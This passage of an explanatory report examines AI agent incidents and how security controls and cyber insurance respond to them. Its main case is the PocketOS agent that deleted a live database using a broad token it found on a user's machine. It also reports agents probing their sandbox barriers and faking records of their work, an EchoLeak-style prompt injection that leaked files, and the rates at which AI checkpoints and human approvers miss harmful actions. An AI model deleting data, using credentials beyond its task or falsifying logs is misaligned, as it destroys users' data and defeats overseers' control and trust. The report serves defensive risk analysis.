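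If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, the delay runs out on Sunday afternoon, so a company that closes for the weekend might not notice in time. The delay also covers only whole volumes, so an agent with a login to the database itself could erase every record and leave the volume in place. The company could then recover the records by restoring the database to an earlier moment. Railway added this feature for Postgres, a common type of database, on 15 May, according to its list of releases.

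A narrower token would probably have stopped the deletion, but Railway's tokens seem to have changed least. Abdelwahab promised only to make clearer how much access each type gives. Railway's *Public API* still lists no ordinary token limited to certain operations. It also recommends the broadest type for personal scripts and local development, even though the PocketOS agent found a token of that type on a user's machine.

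In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a Railway customer, dimau, asked for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete live data. The accepted answer was that Railway had none, and it suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. But the PocketOS agent already had written rules about destructive commands.

Railway offers short-lived tokens through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can manage, and no token stays on the disk. The server limits the agent to a fixed set of tools, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The user also grants access by project,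 which would not separate test and live systems kept in the same project. Railway released the server on 17 April, a week before the deletion. For it to have helped, PocketOS would have had to cancel its old token as well as use the new server.

Railway also blocks AI agents from running the command that deletes individual files inside a volume, according to its manual. The manual mentions no such block on the command that deletes a whole volume, and a caller can skip that command's confirmation step by adding "-y". The agent at PocketOS used neither command and instead sent its request straight to the API.

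Prisma, which makes database software, similarly blocks its most destructive commands until a person consents. It describes a case in which a request to change one field ended with the deletion of 87 tables. Prisma's older warnings named the option that would override them, and an agent trying to finish its job will tend to use that option. A block that needs a person's consent is harder to get around, but it works only if the software detects that an agent is calling it.

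### What ordinary security tools would have detected

Suppose a company in PocketOS's position had all the usual security tools.

| Tool | What it does | Likely result at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Blocks connections to or from unapproved addresses | It lets the request through. Railway's API uses one address for everything, from reading a name to deleting a volume. |
| Endpoint detection | Looks for malicious programs and behaviour on laptops and servers | It raises no alarm. The request came from curl, a standard program that developers use constantly. |
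| Identity and access management | Controls who can use which systems | It accepts the token. With a narrower token, it would have blocked the command. |
| Data-loss prevention | Looks for confidential data leaving the company | It finds nothing, because a deletion sends no data out. |
| Log analysis | Gathers records from many systems and looks for suspicious patterns | It records a successful deletion with a valid token. A rule covering all live storage could raise an alarm, but only afterwards. |
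| Insider-risk monitoring | Compares people's behaviour with their usual pattern | It finds a single command using the founder's own token, with no suspicious build-up. |

Most of these tools depend on an intruder behaving differently from staff, but the PocketOS agent was already on a trusted machine and needed only one command. The command was wrong because it had nothing to do with the agent's task, and none of these tools normally has a record of the task.

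Attackers can exploit the same weakness. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The consultancy Kroll says the attackers used standard utilities and legitimate interfaces, so much of the activity would have looked routine to a traditional monitoring team. This explanation is plausible, though Kroll sells advice on the problem.

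Companies could adapt some of these tools. For example, endpoint software could raise an alarm when a coding agent opens a file containing a credential its task doesn't need. But coding agents read many files, so someone would have to define "doesn't need" narrowly enough to avoid constant false alarms.

### A separate identity and narrower access

In December 2025, OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of the ten most critical agent risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses EchoLeak as the example of an attacker taking over an agent's goal. The list also covers agents that misuse legitimate tools, and credentials that let agents go far beyond their intended scope. The PocketOS incident happened later but fits both descriptions.

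According to the security company Aikido, OWASP's list introduces the principle of least agency, which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a limited task. This goes further than least privilege. For example, a company could let an agent delete test databases but require it to ask for permission before each deletion.

NIST is working on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked companies how they should identify agents, limit their access and trace their actions to a person. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has published a summary of the comments but is still collecting feedback (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST has given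 companies good questions and some early advice, but it has not yet written the practical guide it plans.

NIST's *Back to the Future* gives the early advice to stop letting agents use a person's login. If Alice's agent signs in as Alice, the records can't show which of them made a change, and nobody can revoke the agent's access without also revoking Alice's. An agent should have its own credential, with a recorded link to the person it works for. Kroll adds that each agent needs a named owner, and that companies often leave an agent's credentials active after they stop using it.

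Auth0, which sells login software, describes one such system. The agent proves its identity with a private key or certificate. It then sends a signed request naming itself, the user it is acting for and the service it needs. Auth0 checks the request against the limits set for that agent and returns a token that soon expires. Each agent's credential can cover at most five connections and 20 types of permission, so someone who stole it could not reach everything.

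With a system like this, the PocketOS agent might have received a token that worked only in staging and only for 15 minutes. But it could still have used the old token it found. NIST warns that people often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files, and that most work for anyone who holds them. Companies can tie a token to a cryptographic key so that a copy is useless without the key. They can also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine that contains only the files it needs. A sandbox needs upkeep, because someone has to configure it for each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out.

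Booth and colleagues also ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. This may be the hardest question on their list. If a company grants too little access, the agent keeps getting stuck, which led several models in Anthropic's simulations to probe the barriers around them. If the company grants too much, the agent has more access than it needs, as it did at PocketOS. A reasonable compromise is to start with narrow access and give the agent a proper way to request more, but someone or something has to judge the requests.

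### A checkpoint before each action

A checkpoint examines each command an agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The simplest kind uses fixed rules, like the policy checks in FIDES. A rule might bar agents from deleting live storage. The PocketOS agent's command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a checkpoint would have had to look up whether the volume was live to apply this rule.

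If the checkpoint runs inside the coding tool, an agent can bypass it by finding another route to the API. It is safer for the checkpoint to hold the only credential and send approved commands itself.

Fixed rules can't anticipate every harmful command, so Anthropic uses an AI model as the checkpoint in Claude Code's "auto mode". The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports Anthropic's measurements, in which the checkpoint wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real actions that went too far. An agent taking 1,000 harmless actions a day would face about four needless interruptions, which is a minor inconvenience. But missing about one harmful action in six is too many if the action could destroy a company's only copy of its data. Anthropic says auto mode can't simply replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

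Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher miss rate in an outside test. Across 128 ambiguous scenarios, the checkpoint missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The scenarios were chosen to be difficult, so this isn't the miss rate in everyday use. But it can easily be unclear whether a storage volume is safe to delete, and by its own account, the PocketOS agent guessed wrong about this.

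### Approvals that people read

Alternatively, a person could approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore tested whether people would notice a dangerous command.

Anthropic planted a dangerous command among the requests shown to 1,053 testers. According to the developer site Hyrax, 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers may be less careful than engineers guarding their own systems, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, the gap is large, and the decline over a session is consistent with people getting tired of clicking.

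NIST compares this fatigue to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person approves one. A company that adds approval requests can therefore make each one less useful.

The remedy is to ask users for approval less often and about larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach, not because they see a danger, but they are evidently reading them. Railway's website similarly collects proposed changes into a single list, which the user reviews before any take effect.

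Companies should save individual approvals for actions they can't undo, such as sending a large payment or permanently deleting customer data. The request should show in plain words which system is affected, whether it is live, and whether a recent backup exists, and it should appear somewhere the agent can't click. A deletion that stays reversible for 48 hours may not need approval, so Railway's delay can also reduce the number of requests people have to read.

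Fewer interruptions may also speed up work. Anthropic says business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. But customers chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been more productive anyway.

### Limits, backups and a way to stop

Rate limits restrict how many actions an agent can take in a given time. Railway's API allows Pro customers 50 requests a second. This protects Railway from overload, but it doesn't protect a customer from an agent that can delete everything with one request. A useful limit would cap the harmful action itself, for example at one volume deletion a day.

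Agents also need limits on total spending. Even with the retailer's cap of £200 per refund, 100 wrong refunds in a day could cost £20,000. A daily limit would prevent this, and the payment service should enforce it because the agent might ignore a written instruction. Railway added usage limits to its command-line tool in July 2026, which can prevent an unexpected bill but don't protect data.

Backups protect against a wider range of failures, but only if the agent can't reach them, and it could reach PocketOS's recent ones. A company should keep at least one copy in a separate account and never store the credential for that account on a machine where an agent works. It should also practise restoring that copy. If PocketOS had done this, it might have discovered before April how old its newest usable backup was.

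In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advised companies to have ways to interrupt or halt an agent. A stop button would have been too slow to help PocketOS, but it could have limited AISI's worst incident, which lasted more than a day.

Closing the agent's window may not stop it, because jobs it has already started can continue on other machines. To stop an agent properly, staff need to cancel its credentials, end its processes and clear any queued work. They should rehearse this on a working agent and time it. If the agent's tokens last 15 minutes and the company can't cancel them early, the agent may keep its access for up to 15 minutes after someone decides to stop it.

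### Logs that connect instruction, permission and action

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway had the command and PocketOS had the agent's conversation, but neither was a complete record.

Booth and colleagues ask how to keep records that nobody can secretly alter and that link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. For each important action, a useful log would contain:

- the person who assigned the task, and the exact instruction
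- the agent's identity, model version and settings
- the credential it used and what that credential allowed
- the rule or person that approved the action
- the exact command and its result.

With these details, an investigator could check each of the three meanings of "authorised" separately. Insurers are also likely to ask about these records before offering cover.

The systems that carry out the commands should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents found that some of them faked records of what they had done. Even an accurate log can mislead if it records only the permission and the action. According to the trade publication Enterprise Security Tech, several governments' cyber agencies have warned that an agent with excessive permissions can approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in audit logs.

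### How far access control goes

Amazon blamed the AWS outage on a misconfigured role, and much official advice supports its emphasis on ordinary access control. NIST describes shared logins, long-lived tokens and excessive permissions as problems that security staff have faced for decades. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in other countries, treats agent security as part of general cyber security, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Most of the controls an agent needs already exist in some form, so a company with a limited budget should start by removing access its agents don't need.

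But agents also make access control harder to get right. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may try to gain more by looking for forgotten credentials or exploiting a weakness. An agent could therefore use any old token on a machine, including tokens that caused no trouble for years because no employee went looking for them.

Access control also can't check whether an agent is using a permission sensibly. ASD (2026) warned in August that agents may find shortcuts that achieve the stated goal but conflict with what the user wanted. The retailer's agent must be able to issue refunds, some of which may be wrong. Similarly, a correctly configured role for repairing an AWS service would still have to allow some changes that could break it.

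## Which existing insurance policy would pay

A company whose controls fail will probably claim on the cyber policy it already has. Whether it recovers anything depends on how that policy defines a few terms. There is no publicly known decision by a court or an insurer on a claim for a deletion like the one at PocketOS or a theft like EchoLeak, so the company and its insurer would have to argue from the policy's wording.

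Three policy wordings are available in enough detail to try this. Coalition (2026) arranges cyber cover on behalf of Allianz and other insurers. Its policy for the town council of Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, which the council published, ran for a year from June 2025 and cost £198, including tax, for up to £250,000 of cover. Tokio Marine HCC's *CyberGuard Plus policy* (2026) is a specimen policy for British businesses. Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance* combines the London insurer's clauses with examples of what they do and don't cover.

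Suppose a software company's coding agent deletes the company's live database, which a hosting company stores. As at PocketOS, no outsider is involved, the software company restores an old backup the next day, and the recent records come back after three days. Suppose also that an attack like EchoLeak succeeds at another company, and its assistant sends a stranger customers' personal details and the company's product plans.

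| Clause | The agent deletes the database | The assistant leaks the files |
|---|---|---|
| Security failure | Doubtful. Nobody broke in, and the credential was valid. | Arguable. The outsider never logged in but did direct the company's system. |
| System failure | Likely on the company's own server, doubtful at a hosting company. | No. Nothing stopped working. |
| Data restoration | Depends on the policy. Some insurers pay only after a security failure. | No. The original files are intact. |
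| Business interruption | Only if the outage outlasts the waiting period. | No, unless the company has to shut systems down. |
| Privacy liability | Possible, because personal records were unavailable. | Likely for the customers' details, but not for the product plans. |

### Unauthorised access or use

Tokio Marine HCC and Beazley use "security breach" for what other insurers call a security failure, and both count unauthorised access to a system, or unauthorised use of it, as a breach. Beazley defines unauthorised use to include use by an unauthorised person and "the use of computer systems in an unauthorized manner".

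After the deletion, the policyholder would argue that it was unauthorised because nobody had asked for it, and the insurer would argue that it was authorised because the system had accepted a valid token. Beazley's definition helps the policyholder because it covers how someone uses a system as well as who uses it. But under Beazley's wording there must also have been "a failure of computer security" to prevent the use, and the insurer could say that the security worked as the company had set it up. The policyholder has a reasonable case under this wording and a weaker one under Tokio Marine HCC's, which doesn't define "unauthorised".

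The leak is easier to call unauthorised use, because a stranger with no right to use the assistant decided what it searched for and where it sent the results. The insurer could reply that anyone may send an email and that the assistant was allowed to read every file it opened. But if a burglar persuaded a security guard to carry out a safe, most people would say the burglar had used the guard. The policyholder should usually win this argument, although it would be much harder to win under a policy that covered only unauthorised access, and not use.

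### A failure on someone else's computer

System failure cover suits an agent's accident better because it doesn't require an attacker. Tokio Marine HCC covers an unplanned outage or "degradation of service" and gives administrative and programming errors as examples. Beazley covers "an unintentional and unplanned interruption of computer systems". If an agent wiped a database on the company's own server, the resulting outage should meet both definitions.

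The insurer might object that the agent deleted the database intentionally. The insurer would have to show that the agent's intention counts as the company's, which is as uncertain here as it was for OpenAI's agents. The objection would be stronger in a case like the AWS outage. If an engineer approved Kiro's proposal to delete and recreate the environment, a person had planned at least a short interruption, though not one that lasted so long.

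Tokio Marine HCC's policy also counts "any agent" working under the policyholder's direction and supervision as an insured, and it excludes deliberate acts by an insured. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, so the word almost certainly doesn't refer to software. Even if it did, and an AI agent's act were treated as deliberate, the policyholder might still recover, because the exclusion doesn't apply to an insured who neither took part in the act nor knew of it beforehand.

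The bigger obstacle is that a hosting company held the database. Tokio Marine HCC's main cover for lost income applies only to systems that the policyholder operates and either owns or leases. The software company could argue that it leased the storage and operated the database on it. The insurer would reply that the hosting company owned and ran the machines.

Tokio Marine HCC also sells cover for accidents at suppliers, but only if they result from damage to equipment or storage media, or from "administrative or operational mistakes by a Service Provider". Here PocketOS's agent made the mistake. PocketOS could have blamed Railway for deleting volumes without a delay and for keeping backups in the same volume, as its founder did in public. An insurer would probably answer that these were design features, not operational mistakes.

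Beazley's supplier cover applies to an unplanned interruption of systems that a supplier operates, whoever made the mistake, provided that the policyholder has a written contract with the supplier. This case may not qualify, because the hosting company's platform kept running and only one customer's storage disappeared. Coalition excludes interruptions at website hosts and server services, with an exception for lost income when the supplier suffers its own security failure. A company insured by Coalition would therefore want to show that its host had worked perfectly, whereas under Beazley's supplier clause it would need to show that the host's systems had been interrupted.

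The company could therefore find that neither its cover for its own systems nor its cover for its suppliers' systems pays for the deletion. Many companies rent their databases, so this gap could lead to more rejected claims than any argument about AI. Before buying a policy, a company should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that a rented database counts as its own system.

### Lost data and lost income

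The insurers differ most on restoring data. Under its published clause, Beazley pays only after a security breach, so an accidental deletion wouldn't qualify unless the company could show that it involved unauthorised use. The data must also be on the company's own or leased systems and "subject to regular back-up procedures", a condition that a company whose newest usable backup is three months old might not meet. Coalition pays after either a security failure or a systems failure. Corvus Insurance also covers system failures, as well as what it calls contingent system failures.

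Tokio Marine HCC covers data that a supplier holds for the policyholder, but only if a system failure damaged it. At PocketOS, the loss of the data caused the outage, so a strict insurer could say that the events happened in the wrong order to qualify. The policyholder would answer that the deletion and the outage were one failure, which seems the more natural reading.

Rebuilding records takes a lot of staff time. Tokio Marine HCC counts the hours employees spend recreating data as a recoverable cost. Beazley's guidance lists overtime and temporary staff as recoverable costs but treats ordinary wages as part of lost income, which the insured company can recover only if it has lost revenue. The day PocketOS's founder spent helping customers piece their bookings together would therefore be worth more under Tokio Marine HCC's policy than under Beazley's.

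Business interruption cover starts only after a waiting period, which is eight hours for most causes in the town council's policy. Suppose a company loses £1,000 of profit for each hour of an outage and the insurer pays only for the hours after the waiting period. The company would recover £5,000 for a 13-hour outage, the length reported for AWS Cost Explorer. It would recover £64,000 if the outage were counted as the full three days until its records were restored. Tokio Marine HCC's wording supports the longer count because the period it covers includes degraded service and lasts until the system is back to its earlier condition, or could have been with reasonable speed.

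But a company like PocketOS might have little lost income to claim. Customers on a monthly subscription keep paying through a weekend of disruption unless they cancel. Beazley's guidance also excludes sales that are delayed but not lost from lost income. The car rental firms suffered most of the harm in the PocketOS incident, and their losses would reach an insurer mainly as claims against PocketOS.

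### Stolen details, stolen plans and stolen money

Privacy cover mostly does not depend on whether access was unauthorised. Beazley defines a data breach as the theft, loss or unauthorised disclosure of personal information or other companies' confidential information. Tokio Marine HCC similarly covers the theft or loss of such information. Neither insurer requires a break-in, and both extend this cover to systems that a supplier runs for the policyholder. The company whose assistant leaked its customers' details should therefore be able to claim the cost of lawyers, investigators and notifying the people affected, and of defending itself if they sue.

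Tokio Marine HCC's definition of private information covers personal details and other parties' secrets, but not the policyholder's own secrets, such as the product plans. If the assistant had leaked only the plans, the company would need to prove a security breach before the insurer paid for an investigation, and the claim would depend on whether injection counts as unauthorised use. Even if the company proved a breach, a Beazley policy wouldn't pay for the commercial value of lost trade secrets, so the company would bear what might be its largest loss.

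The company would also have to prove what happened. Tokio Marine HCC requires "clear evidence" that a covered event directly caused the loss, and an executive must first discover the event during the policy period. An attack like EchoLeak hides its source, and the most useful records may be on the supplier's servers.

Privacy cover could also apply to the deleted database. Tokio Marine HCC counts "the inability to access or failure to provide Private Information" as a privacy breach, and the software company couldn't provide its customers' recent booking records for three days. Chubb's sample policy for small businesses covers the cost of responding to an insured's failure to properly handle, store or protect certain information, and this cover doesn't require an attacker either.

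If hidden instructions made an agent send money instead of files, the company would claim on its payment fraud cover, which insurers wrote for cases where a person is deceived. Tokio Marine HCC covers payments by "You, an Executive or an Employee, acting in good faith". "You" means the company, which could argue that it made the payment through its agent. Beazley excludes fraudulent instructions that the policyholder hasn't first authenticated by a separate method, such as a phone call. An agent that pays based on a single email would never meet that condition, so a company should build the second check into its payment system before it lets an agent make transfers.

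### What insurers say they intend

Insurers' public statements are more reassuring than some of these clauses. QBE, which sees AI as a "risk amplifier", told Reuters that its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. A spokesperson for Beazley said that companies want broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that the insurer is developing new cover as risks emerge. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said underwriters recognise that they need to keep offering a product that covers such events. Reuters found that most insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI and few were adding exclusions.

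QBE's position works well for the leak, because stolen customer data is a conventional cyber incident however the thief obtained it. It helps less with the deletion, where the disagreement is over whether an accident caused by a company's own agent is a conventional incident. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla AI, told Reuters that some agent losses will "absolutely" fall within cyber policies, but that the harder cases involve no conventional attacker and perhaps no misused credential. Armilla sells separate AI insurance and gains if buyers believe their cyber policies have gaps, but the policy wordings examined here do raise the difficulty he describes.

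Jenny Soubra of Verisk Underwriting Solutions described an even harder case, in which an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision. Some insurers may class that as a non-cyber event. For example, if a purchasing agent orders ten times too much stock, a cyber policy would probably pay nothing, because no system has failed and no data has leaked.

Lawyers who advise policyholders caution against assuming that every loss caused by an agent needs a new insurance product. The law firm Morgan Lewis argues that cover is unlikely to depend simply on whether autonomous technology was involved, and that existing cyber policies may pay if an agent causes a recognised event such as a data breach or a network interruption. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, calls cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI risks for now. The law blog Regulation Tomorrow calls it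 a common misconception that cyber insurance adequately covers AI liability, but its warning mostly concerns biased decisions, bad advice and copyright claims, and Fenwick agrees that a cyber policy alone is unlikely to be enough for those.

### An endorsement that names prompt injection

Insurers often clarify a policy with an endorsement, a document that adds, limits or removes cover in the standard wording. The town council's policy includes an "Affirmative AI Endorsement", which expressly grants cover. In it, Coalition extends the definition of a security failure to include an "AI security event", which it defines as a failure of computer security "caused by any artificial intelligence technology", including through prompt injection. The event must also result in damage to data or software, the spread of malicious code, a denial-of-service attack, or access or use that the policyholder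 did not authorise.

The endorsement improves coverage for the leak. It names the attack and extends the definition of a data breach to match, so the insurer could hardly argue that an injection isn't a security event.

The endorsement is less clear about an agent that nobody attacked. The policyholder would point to the destroyed data and to the phrase "any artificial intelligence technology", which includes its own agent. Nothing in the definition requires an outsider. The insurer would reply that there must still be a failure of security. An agent that deletes a database with a valid token hasn't defeated any security, and both examples in the definition, machine learning and "prompt injection exploits", appear in a document mainly about attacks. Courts often interpret real ambiguity against the insurer that wrote the policy, which could help the policyholder. The policyholder would have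 a better chance if its agent had bypassed a control, as agents did in several of the 2026 tests, than if the agent had used a permission it should never have had.

Coalition sells another AI endorsement, for deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people. Leung and colleagues say it covers the cost of responding to such an impersonation. It would not cover the deletion or the leak. Buyers should therefore check which AI events an endorsement covers rather than rely on its title.

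### A $500,000 sublimit on a $5 million policy

An endorsement can also grant cover but restrict it with a sublimit, which is a cap on one type of loss that is lower than the policy's overall limit. The town council's policy, for example, has a sublimit of £62,500 for fraudulent transfers, and any payment for them counts towards the overall limit of £250,000. Regulation Tomorrow reports that insurers have recently begun to add sublimits for AI losses to cyber policies.

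Suppose a company has a cyber policy with a $5 million limit and a $100,000 retention, and its AI agent causes a covered loss of $3 million. Without a sublimit, the insurer pays $2.9 million. If the policy has a $500,000 sublimit for AI losses, a tenth of the full limit, the insurer pays $500,000 and the company bears the other $2.5 million.

The sublimit may still be worth having if the standard wording might not have covered the loss at all. Ignoring legal costs, a guaranteed $500,000 is worth the same on average as a 17% chance of $2.9 million. A company that thinks its chance of winning under the standard wording is higher than 17% would therefore expect to lose money by accepting the sublimit. On a loss of $600,000 or less, the sublimit costs nothing, because the insurer would have paid no more than $500,000 anyway.

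The wording that triggers the sublimit matters as much as the amount. If the sublimit applied to any loss "involving" AI, the insurer could use it to cap a claim for an attack like JADEPUFFER, where the AI belonged to the attacker. The victim would then recover less for an ordinary ransomware loss only because the attacker had automated the work. A buyer should try to restrict the sublimit to losses caused by AI systems that the company itself runs, and preferably to losses the standard policy doesn't already cover.

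### When customers claim

The rental firms that lost bookings would have a claim against the software company, but cyber insurance often doesn't cover such claims. Tokio Marine HCC, for example, excludes customers' claims over the insured company's professional services, with exceptions for privacy. The software company would need technology errors and omissions cover.

Coalition's policy has an optional part that covers mistakes in services provided to others for a fee under a written contract, including software that customers use over the internet. A rental firm could claim that the company carelessly left a powerful token where its agent could find it. That is an allegation of ordinary negligence, and the agent's involvement shouldn't prevent cover. The town council had not bought this option, presumably because it doesn't sell technology.

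Errors and omissions cover would not replace the software company's own lost income. Coalition's version also excludes breaches of guarantees and of promises that go beyond reasonable care, so a supplier that had promised its customers 99.99% availability might have to pay their compensation itself.

Fenwick points out that the type of insurance that applies to an AI loss often depends on how the claimant describes the loss. The same action by an agent could lead to several kinds of claim. A rental firm that complains about missing personal records has made a privacy claim, and one that complains about faulty software has made an errors and omissions claim. If investors alleged that managers had misled them about the company's safeguards, their claim would fall under directors' and officers' insurance. A company that buys each policy from a different insurer could find that each insurer has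 excluded the part of the loss it expected another to cover.

Fenwick also reports that some insurers are declining to cover AI-generated outputs under errors and omissions policies, while others are adding lists of AI events they will cover. An insurer might later argue that any event missing from such a list isn't insured.

### Exclusions for generative AI

General liability insurance covers businesses against claims by the public, mainly for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. In the US, many insurers use standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered optional exclusions for generative AI. CG 40 47 removes all three kinds of cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI, while CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.

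Neither form would have made much difference at PocketOS, because general liability policies don't usually treat lost data as property damage. The forms could matter for an agent that affects physical things. Suppose an agent manages a refrigerated warehouse and turns off the cooling to save electricity, spoiling a customer's food. The customer's claim would be for property damage, and CG 40 47 might exclude it.

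Generative AI usually means a system that produces new content, such as text, images or computer code. The warehouse company would argue that an action spoiled the food, and that nothing the agent wrote harmed anyone. The insurer would say that a language model generated the command to turn off the cooling, so the damage arose out of generative AI. The insurer's argument is strong, because an agent built on a language model acts by generating text that other software carries out, and "arising out of" requires only a loose connection. But an older control program that made the same mistake wouldn't be generative AI, so two warehouses could suffer identical losses and only one would be covered.

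Leung and colleagues studied 55 AI threats and found public wording that directly supported applying the ISO exclusions to only three, but they expect the exclusions to have a wider effect in practice. They found that an exclusion from the US insurer W. R. Berkley would apply to 39 of the threats. Berkley filed this "absolute" exclusion, form PC 51380, in late 2025 for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability insurance, and it isn't limited to generative AI. Fenwick describes such exclusions as applying to claims that arise from any use, development or deployment of AI. A policyholder could not avoid such wording by arguing that an agent acted rather than generated content.

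A software company's cyber policy could therefore cover its own outage while its errors and omissions policy excludes every customer's claim about that outage. Leung and colleagues list a separate Berkley exclusion for general liability, which might leave the warehouse company without cover too.

### From silent cyber to silent AI

Many older policies don't mention AI. "Silent AI" refers to AI losses that a policy neither expressly covers nor excludes. The name comes from "silent cyber", a problem that became prominent after NotPetya, destructive malware that spread through companies around the world in 2017. Insurers discovered that they might have to pay for cyber losses under property and other policies that they hadn't priced to include those losses.

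Lloyd's of London responded in July 2019 with Market Bulletin Y5258. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the bulletin required every policy to make clear whether it covered losses from a cyber event, by either granting or excluding the cover. Lloyd's applied the rule first to insurance for policyholders' own property damage, then to liability insurance and reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Insurers could still choose not to offer cyber cover, but buyers could find out before a loss whether they had it.

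Fenwick expects AI to follow a similar path, but faster and less evenly. Some insurers are adding explicit cover for AI, while others are adding exclusions. These changes may be hard to spot, because an insurer can narrow cover by revising a definition or adding a question about AI to the application form. Reuters found few exclusions, but it was writing about cyber policies, and Fenwick finds the most significant restrictions in insurance for managers and employers.

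An AI event is also harder to define than a cyber event, which usually has some recognisable sign, such as malicious code or an intrusion. Leung and colleagues point out that AI might be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to bring it about, the product that failed or merely part of the background. If Lloyd's reused its 2019 rule with "AI event" in place of "cyber event", insurers and policyholders would immediately disagree about what counted. A rule based on the role AI played would be more useful. It could require each policy to state separately whether it covers an attacker's use of AI, a manipulated agent, and an agent that causes harm with nobody steering it.

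So far, the US regulatory guidance that Leung and colleagues reviewed deals with how insurers use AI themselves, not with whether their policies cover customers' AI losses. Regulation Tomorrow cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI. The survey did not measure how large the losses were or whether insurers paid.

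### Fifty-five threats and 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to map which AI losses insurers claim to cover. They listed 55 threats, drawing on catalogues by OWASP and other security organisations, and compared each with 26 insurance products. Fourteen offer some kind of AI cover, six are ordinary insurance, such as standard cyber, and six are exclusions or expected exclusions.

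Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, with AI models helping to find sources and check consistency. A threat was "affirmative" if public material named it or described it broadly enough, "excluded" if the insurer expressly ruled it out, and "silent" if the wording left the matter open. When the three disagreed, they discussed the evidence, and if they still couldn't agree, they chose the more cautious code.

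| Code | Combinations | Share of those with a public position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | Not counted |

The 52.7% is based on what insurers say in public, including in marketing, so it does not show what share of AI claims they would pay. Leung and colleagues did not study the contracts customers sign, and they describe their count of affirmative cover as an upper bound. The result also depends on the choice of products, since more than half of the 26 were included because they offer AI cover. Standard cyber insurance counts as one product, the same as a start-up's policy with hardly any customers. Some threats also overlap, such as prompt injection and indirect prompt injection, which have separate entries although they nearly always raise the same insurance question.

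The town council's policy shows how much a contract can differ from a public claim. Leung and colleagues coded Coalition's AI endorsement for cyber policies as affirmative for 41 of the 55 threats, including hallucination (a model making up false information). The council's endorsement doesn't mention hallucination and applies only when the security of a computer system fails, so it would seem not to cover a chatbot that invented a refund policy. Coalition may use broader wording elsewhere, but a buyer who relied on the study's count could get much less cover than expected from an endorsement like the council's.

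The study is more useful for comparing threats. Several insurance products named hallucination or copyright infringement, but none expressly covered or excluded Willison's combination of three ingredients, which made EchoLeak possible. Leung and colleagues conclude that a company should remove one of the three before seeking insurance, and that underwriters should ask about the combination when deciding whether to offer cover.

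A follow-up study compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products offered cover for model drift, a gradual decline in accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three offered cover for deepfake fraud, the most common type of recent incident. Drift may be under-reported, since a slow decline rarely makes the news, and public incidents aren't insurance claims. Even so, a buyer can't assume that the threats insurers advertise most are the most likely to cause a loss.

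## AIUC-1 and insurance written for agents

A few insurers and start-ups now sell policies written for AI agents. These can be clearer than a standard cyber policy about which losses are covered, but insurers have hardly any past claims to price them from. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, tries to make up for the lack of claims data with tests. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and, as Fortune (2025) reported, plans to develop insurance, audits and certification for agents together.

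### How certification works

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 130 controls under those requirements. Half are mandatory, and the rest depend on what the agent does.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The agent's owner would show the settings that restrict it to approved tools, the caps on its transactions and the records of what it did. Approval by a person is optional. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority.

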